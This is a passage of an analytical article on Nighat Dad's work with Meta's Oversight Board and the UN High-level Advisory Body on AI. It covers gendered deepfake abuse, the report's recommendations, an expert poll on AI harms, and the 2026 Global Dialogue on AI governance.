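Dad works with platforms but still criticizes them. In her introduction to *DRF Annual Report 2025*, compiled by Jawad (2026), she wrote that platforms had failed "repeatedly, and at scale" to moderate harm in languages other than English and in moments of crisis. In September 2025, DRF co-hosted a session on Meta's changing approach to moderation and the role of trusted partners.

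DRF's experience with Urdu slang and religious insinuation supports Dad's point about language. But the Board's cases also show that some reports never reach a human moderator, a more basic failure that affects English speakers too. When the Scottish councillor reported the fake of herself and then appealed, no human at Meta reviewed either request. Hiring more moderators who understand Urdu would therefore help only with reports that reach them.

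### Money, speed and advice that Meta can refuse

Meta funds the Oversight Board, which judges the company's decisions. Defenders of this arrangement usually point out that the money goes into an irrevocable trust, that Meta cannot remove members and that it has had no role in choosing them since 2023. Dad joined before Meta gave up that role. These protections make it hard for Meta to punish the Board for a particular ruling, but they don't oblige the company to keep paying.

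That weakness became clear in 2026. In April, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta might stop funding the Board after 2028, had already cut its funding significantly and was referring fewer cases to it. In May, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the Board's work through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases. The sum was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) noted that in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

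Critics also say the Board hears few cases and takes a long time over them. Its ruling on the Scottish councillor came ten months after the post. DRF's escalations are far more useful to a woman facing blackmail, because Meta usually answers them within days. The Board argues that a single case can lead to a rule that protects many people, but this depends on Meta accepting its advice.

Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board issued between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. But that figure counts small and large changes equally, and Meta and the Board do not always agree on what counts as implementation. The Board said 73 recommendations were still in progress in May 2026. Almost two years after its ruling on sexual deepfakes, the Board said Meta had "not meaningfully implemented" the changes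 to the wording and placement of the company's ban on them.

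## The UN Advisory Body and its 2024 report

Dad next joined the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Governments did not have to follow its advice, whereas Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. António Guterres convened the body on 26 October 2023, for 12 months, to recommend how countries should govern AI together. He chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The nominations came from governments and a public call.

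The members included academics, officials, campaigners and executives from large AI companies. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the Body with Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government official responsible for AI. Some biographies of Dad call the Body a "panel", which can lead readers to confuse it with a scientific panel that the UN created later.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report in December 2023, less than two months after it started. It then held 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on single topics with more than 500 participants in total, and received over 250 written submissions. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024.

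In the Digital Rights Foundation's *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General’s High-level Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Dad said she wanted to bring "a global majority world perspective" and to address the "real-time threats and vulnerabilities" that marginalised communities face. DRF's press release said the Body's members would help governments put AI rules into practice "over the course of years", although they had a one-year term and could only give advice.

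### Who takes part in making the rules

Dad had argued for more attention to the Global South before she joined the UN Advisory Body. In 2022 she belonged to a group of 21 experts that the Paris Peace Forum helped assemble. In the Forum's *AI Governance* (2022), she said the Global South was "already behind the Global North" in developing rules for the use of AI. The group's paper called for international protocols and conventions based on human rights.

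The Advisory Body supported a similar complaint by counting how many of the 193 UN member states were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. 118 countries were party to none of the seven, including 48 of the 54 African countries and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group. All 29 countries in the group made up mainly of Western countries were party to at least one.

Pakistan is one of the 118 countries. It belongs to neither the G7 nor the G20, whose statements account for two of the seven initiatives. It was not a member of the Global Partnership on AI when that group's ministers issued their 2022 declaration. It had not adopted the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, or joined the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. It did not sign the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

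The Body also pointed out that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, but no country outside the G7 could have been, because one of the initiatives is a G7 statement. The figure of 118 is more informative because it shows how many countries are missing from the forums that the leading AI powers prefer. However, it leaves out regional agreements and the UN's own work, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

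Dad's 2022 argument was slightly different, because it was about the rules that countries in the Global South make for themselves. A government can sign international declarations without passing any laws at home. Pakistan's lack of a data protection law illustrates the delay she described. The Body's proposal to train public officials in AI governance would address that delay more directly than an invitation to a summit would.

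More seats for states from the Global South would not necessarily give a voice to the people Dad wants to represent, because Pakistan's government, whose PECA amendments she opposed, would be among those invited. The Body tried to address this by recommending that civil society take part in UN discussions alongside governments.

Its own consultations were geographically uneven. Of the 47 events it reported for 2024, it listed 24 under Europe or North America, two under Africa and six under Asia, none of them in South Asia. These regional labels exaggerate the imbalance a little, because some meetings in New York, Washington or Geneva drew people from all over the world.

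### Deepfakes, surveillance and censorship

The Advisory Body came closest to Dad's main subject in a box on AI's effects on society, where it described sexualised deepfakes as a particular concern for women and girls that "may be a form of gender-based violence". Dad calls them violence without qualification. Because the box summarises concerns that came up in the deep dives, the sentence does not commit the Body to any action. The members were much firmer in a box on security, where they wrote that kill decisions "should not be automated" and urged governments to act on calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

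The sentence on sexualised deepfakes appears under the heading "Disinformation and trust", and the Body's list of risks puts deepfakes under "information integrity". Dad objects to this approach. The Body's suggested remedies include systems for detecting deepfakes and common standards for showing where an image came from. These remedies help only when the harm depends on someone believing the fake.

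The box also recommends protection from abusive deepfakes for people "who are not public figures". Read literally, this excludes Azma Bokhari and Meena Majeed, the two politicians depicted in the deepfakes AFP reported on. The Body had reason to consider women like them. UN Women's *Artificial Intelligence to advance gender equality* (2024), a concept note for a meeting in March, includes questions about how to better protect politicians, journalists and human rights defenders, and which gender perspectives the Body's work needed. Dad's own complaint that PECA treats public figures and private individuals alike raises the same problem, because distinguishing between them could leave women politicians with less protection.

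The Body's concerns about surveillance match Dad's fairly well. It wrote that "invidious AI-enabled surveillance" was increasingly documented, and that the growing use of AI by police and border forces raised worries about due process and accountability. It listed facial recognition as a risk to privacy, and tracking in public spaces as a risk to freedom of assembly and movement.

The Body's remedy is much weaker than Dad's. Dad and DRF want Pakistan to pass a data protection law. The Body proposed a global framework for the data that companies use to train AI, and stated that this framework "would not create new data-related rights". The framework would help countries align their existing data protection laws, so it would do little for people in a country without such a law.

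The section on disinformation could even hurt Dad's side in Pakistan. The Body called for rapid removal of content that is likely to deceive people in a way that causes harm or "societal divisions". This is close to PECA's offence of spreading false information likely to cause public fear or unrest, and a minister could quote the Body to defend the law. The Body did ask for safeguards against abuse of such measures "to abet censorship". But it did not specify in that passage whether a court or an official should decide what counts as deceptive, the issue behind Dad's main objection to Pakistan's bill in 2016.

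### Sorting risks by who could be harmed

The report comes closest to Dad's stated aims when it frames AI risks in terms of vulnerability. The Advisory Body proposed asking who is at risk, where they are, and who should be accountable. It thought it would be "a fool's errand" to try to compile a complete and permanent list of AI risks.

For faked nude pictures, the Body's approach would separate a celebrity with lawyers from a woman in a town with no cybercrime office, whose relatives may attack her. That woman needs very fast removal, a confidential way to complain and police she can reach. A list organised by technology would put both cases under image generators, and the obvious response would be to regulate those tools. A government using the Body's approach would still have to decide whose needs to meet first, however, and the Body's own list covers almost everyone, from children to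 financial institutions. The Body chose children as the one vulnerable group to work through in detail.

In May 2024, the UN asked 348 experts from 68 countries how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would get substantially worse within 18 months, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The averages below cover the four areas closest to Dad's work. "Western" means the UN's Western European and Others Group, which also includes countries such as the United States, Australia and Türkiye.

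| Area of harm | Women | Men | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, including impersonation | 4.43 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 4.21 | 3.61 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Human rights violations | 4.12 | 3.49 | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| State uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 3.98 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 3.85 |

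Women and men differed by 0.63 points on human rights violations, the largest gender gap in the poll and about four times the gap between Western and non-Western respondents on the same question. On these subjects, the poll is therefore better evidence for including women than for including the Global South. Answers also varied within the Global South. On AI harms overall, respondents from Africa were the most concerned, at 4.26, while those from Asia and the Pacific averaged 3.79, below the Western figure of 3.93.

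The poll's organisers invited people from UN and Advisory Body networks and then added others, particularly from regions that such discussions often neglect, so the sample was not random. More of the women worked on law, policy or ethics, and more of the men had technical expertise, which may explain part of the gap. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because women were more concerned about AI harms overall both among people who had trained or developed AI and among those who had not.

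None of the 14 areas was specifically about gendered abuse, so the poll can't show how worried experts were about sexual deepfakes. In a separate open question about who might be harmed, 46 of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer named the Global South and 43 named marginalised communities. Respondents also often named women.

### Can any of this be traced to Dad?

The Advisory Body described its report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. Nobody signed individual passages, so it is unclear whether Dad wrote any of the sentences that match her views, argued for them in a meeting, or agreed when someone else proposed them.

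The Body held a deep dive on gender on 7 May 2024 and another on the rule of law, human rights and democracy on 24 May, but its list of consultations gives only topics and dates. There is no public evidence that Dad led or attended either session, or that she drafted any part of the report.

The Body also listed a visit to the UN Commission on the Status of Women on 21 March 2024, probably for the Commission's session that day on AI and gender equality. Dad does not appear in UN Women's biographies of the speakers, which include one Advisory Body member, Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies bias in AI.

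Other people could have brought the same ideas to the Body. Its research lead, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, came from the United Nations University, whose head called gender an "essential cross-cutting issue" in the Body's work. The Indian campaign group IT for Change critiqued the interim report in its *Gender Critique of UN AI Advisory Body's Report*. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change had sat in the same 2022 working group as Dad, so even an argument that closely resembles the working group's paper might not have come through Dad.

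Guterres also knew Dad's views when he appointed her. Arab News' *Pakistan’s Nighat Dad included in UN high-level advisory body on AI* reported that the UN had praised her commitment to inclusive dialogue on new technologies. If he chose several members partly because they held such views, the report would reflect those views even if no member persuaded another.

The timing of the vulnerability-based framing is the most suggestive evidence that Dad influenced the report. She spoke about the "vulnerabilities" of marginalised communities when she joined, and the interim report used the framing two months later. But the word is common in human rights work, development policy and computer security, and many of the other 38 members would have used it too. Drafts with members' comments, or accounts from people who took part in the discussions, would be much stronger evidence.

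### Seven recommendations and no enforcement agency

The final report contains seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare ways of governing AI |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and find gaps |
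| Capacity development network | Train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data |
| Global fund | Help pay for computing, data and tools in countries that lack them |
| Data framework | Set principles for the collection and use of AI training data |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

None of the report's recommendations is specifically about gendered abuse. The scientific panel could publish a special report on it, and governments could raise it in the policy dialogue, but neither would be required to. The data framework is meant to promote linguistic diversity, which might eventually help companies build software that recognises abuse in Urdu.

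One possible reason is that gender was supposed to be part of all the Body's work, as the head of the United Nations University had described it. When a theme is assigned to every chapter, it can easily happen that nobody takes responsibility for it. On the other hand, a separate recommendation on women might have let governments ignore the subject everywhere else.

The Body acknowledged that people had pressed it to show how marginalised groups would be represented in practice. Some of those it consulted wanted a new institution with "muscle and teeth". Its terms of reference had allowed it to make detailed recommendations for an international AI agency, but it decided not to propose one. It argued that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Feedback also suggested that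 countries would first have to agree on a treaty for the agency to enforce.

These reasons are sensible, but the Advisory Body's conditions for reconsidering would not help Dad's clients. It wrote that a stronger institution might become necessary if AI's risks grew "more serious, and more concentrated". It listed as possible triggers AI systems that nobody can control, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. Sexual deepfakes harm many people in separate incidents, so they would probably never meet these conditions. Even if they did, an agency that answers to governments would be poorly placed to protect women whose own governments ignore their complaints.

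### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

UN member states took up the first two recommendations. They committed to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly later established it through resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations (2026). The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel is separate from the Advisory Body, whose one-year mandate had already ended.

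The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries. If all 163 were UN members, 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count took part. On this measure the Dialogue is a large improvement, although attending a two-day meeting is easier than negotiating an agreement.

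Access for civil society was less impressive. Two days after the opening, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre in Delhi brought participants together to assess the event. According to the Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, some organisations complained that they had no chance to engage, and participants described certain consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Those in the human rights group found the Dialogue weaker on human rights than they had wanted. The participants already cared about these issues, so their disappointment may not be typical.

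Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, admitted that women's groups were among the missing voices, partly because of language barriers. The programme did include a 45-minute session on gender-responsive AI governance, advertised in Globethics' *Gendering AI* (2026).

The scientific panel presented its first report at the Dialogue and warned that existing safeguards could not keep up with AI, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Some participants in the Global Network Initiative meeting thought the panel had put opportunities first and neglected harms that depend on local context. If they were right, the panel had not fully followed the Advisory Body's advice to ask who is at risk and where.

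Dad does not appear to have commented publicly on the panel or the Dialogue. Pakistan's government has commented on the wider question of who controls AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, it backed calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). That warning concerns access for countries, whereas access for women's groups will depend partly on the next Dialogue, in New York in 2027. López has urged participants to make a deliberate effort to include these groups.
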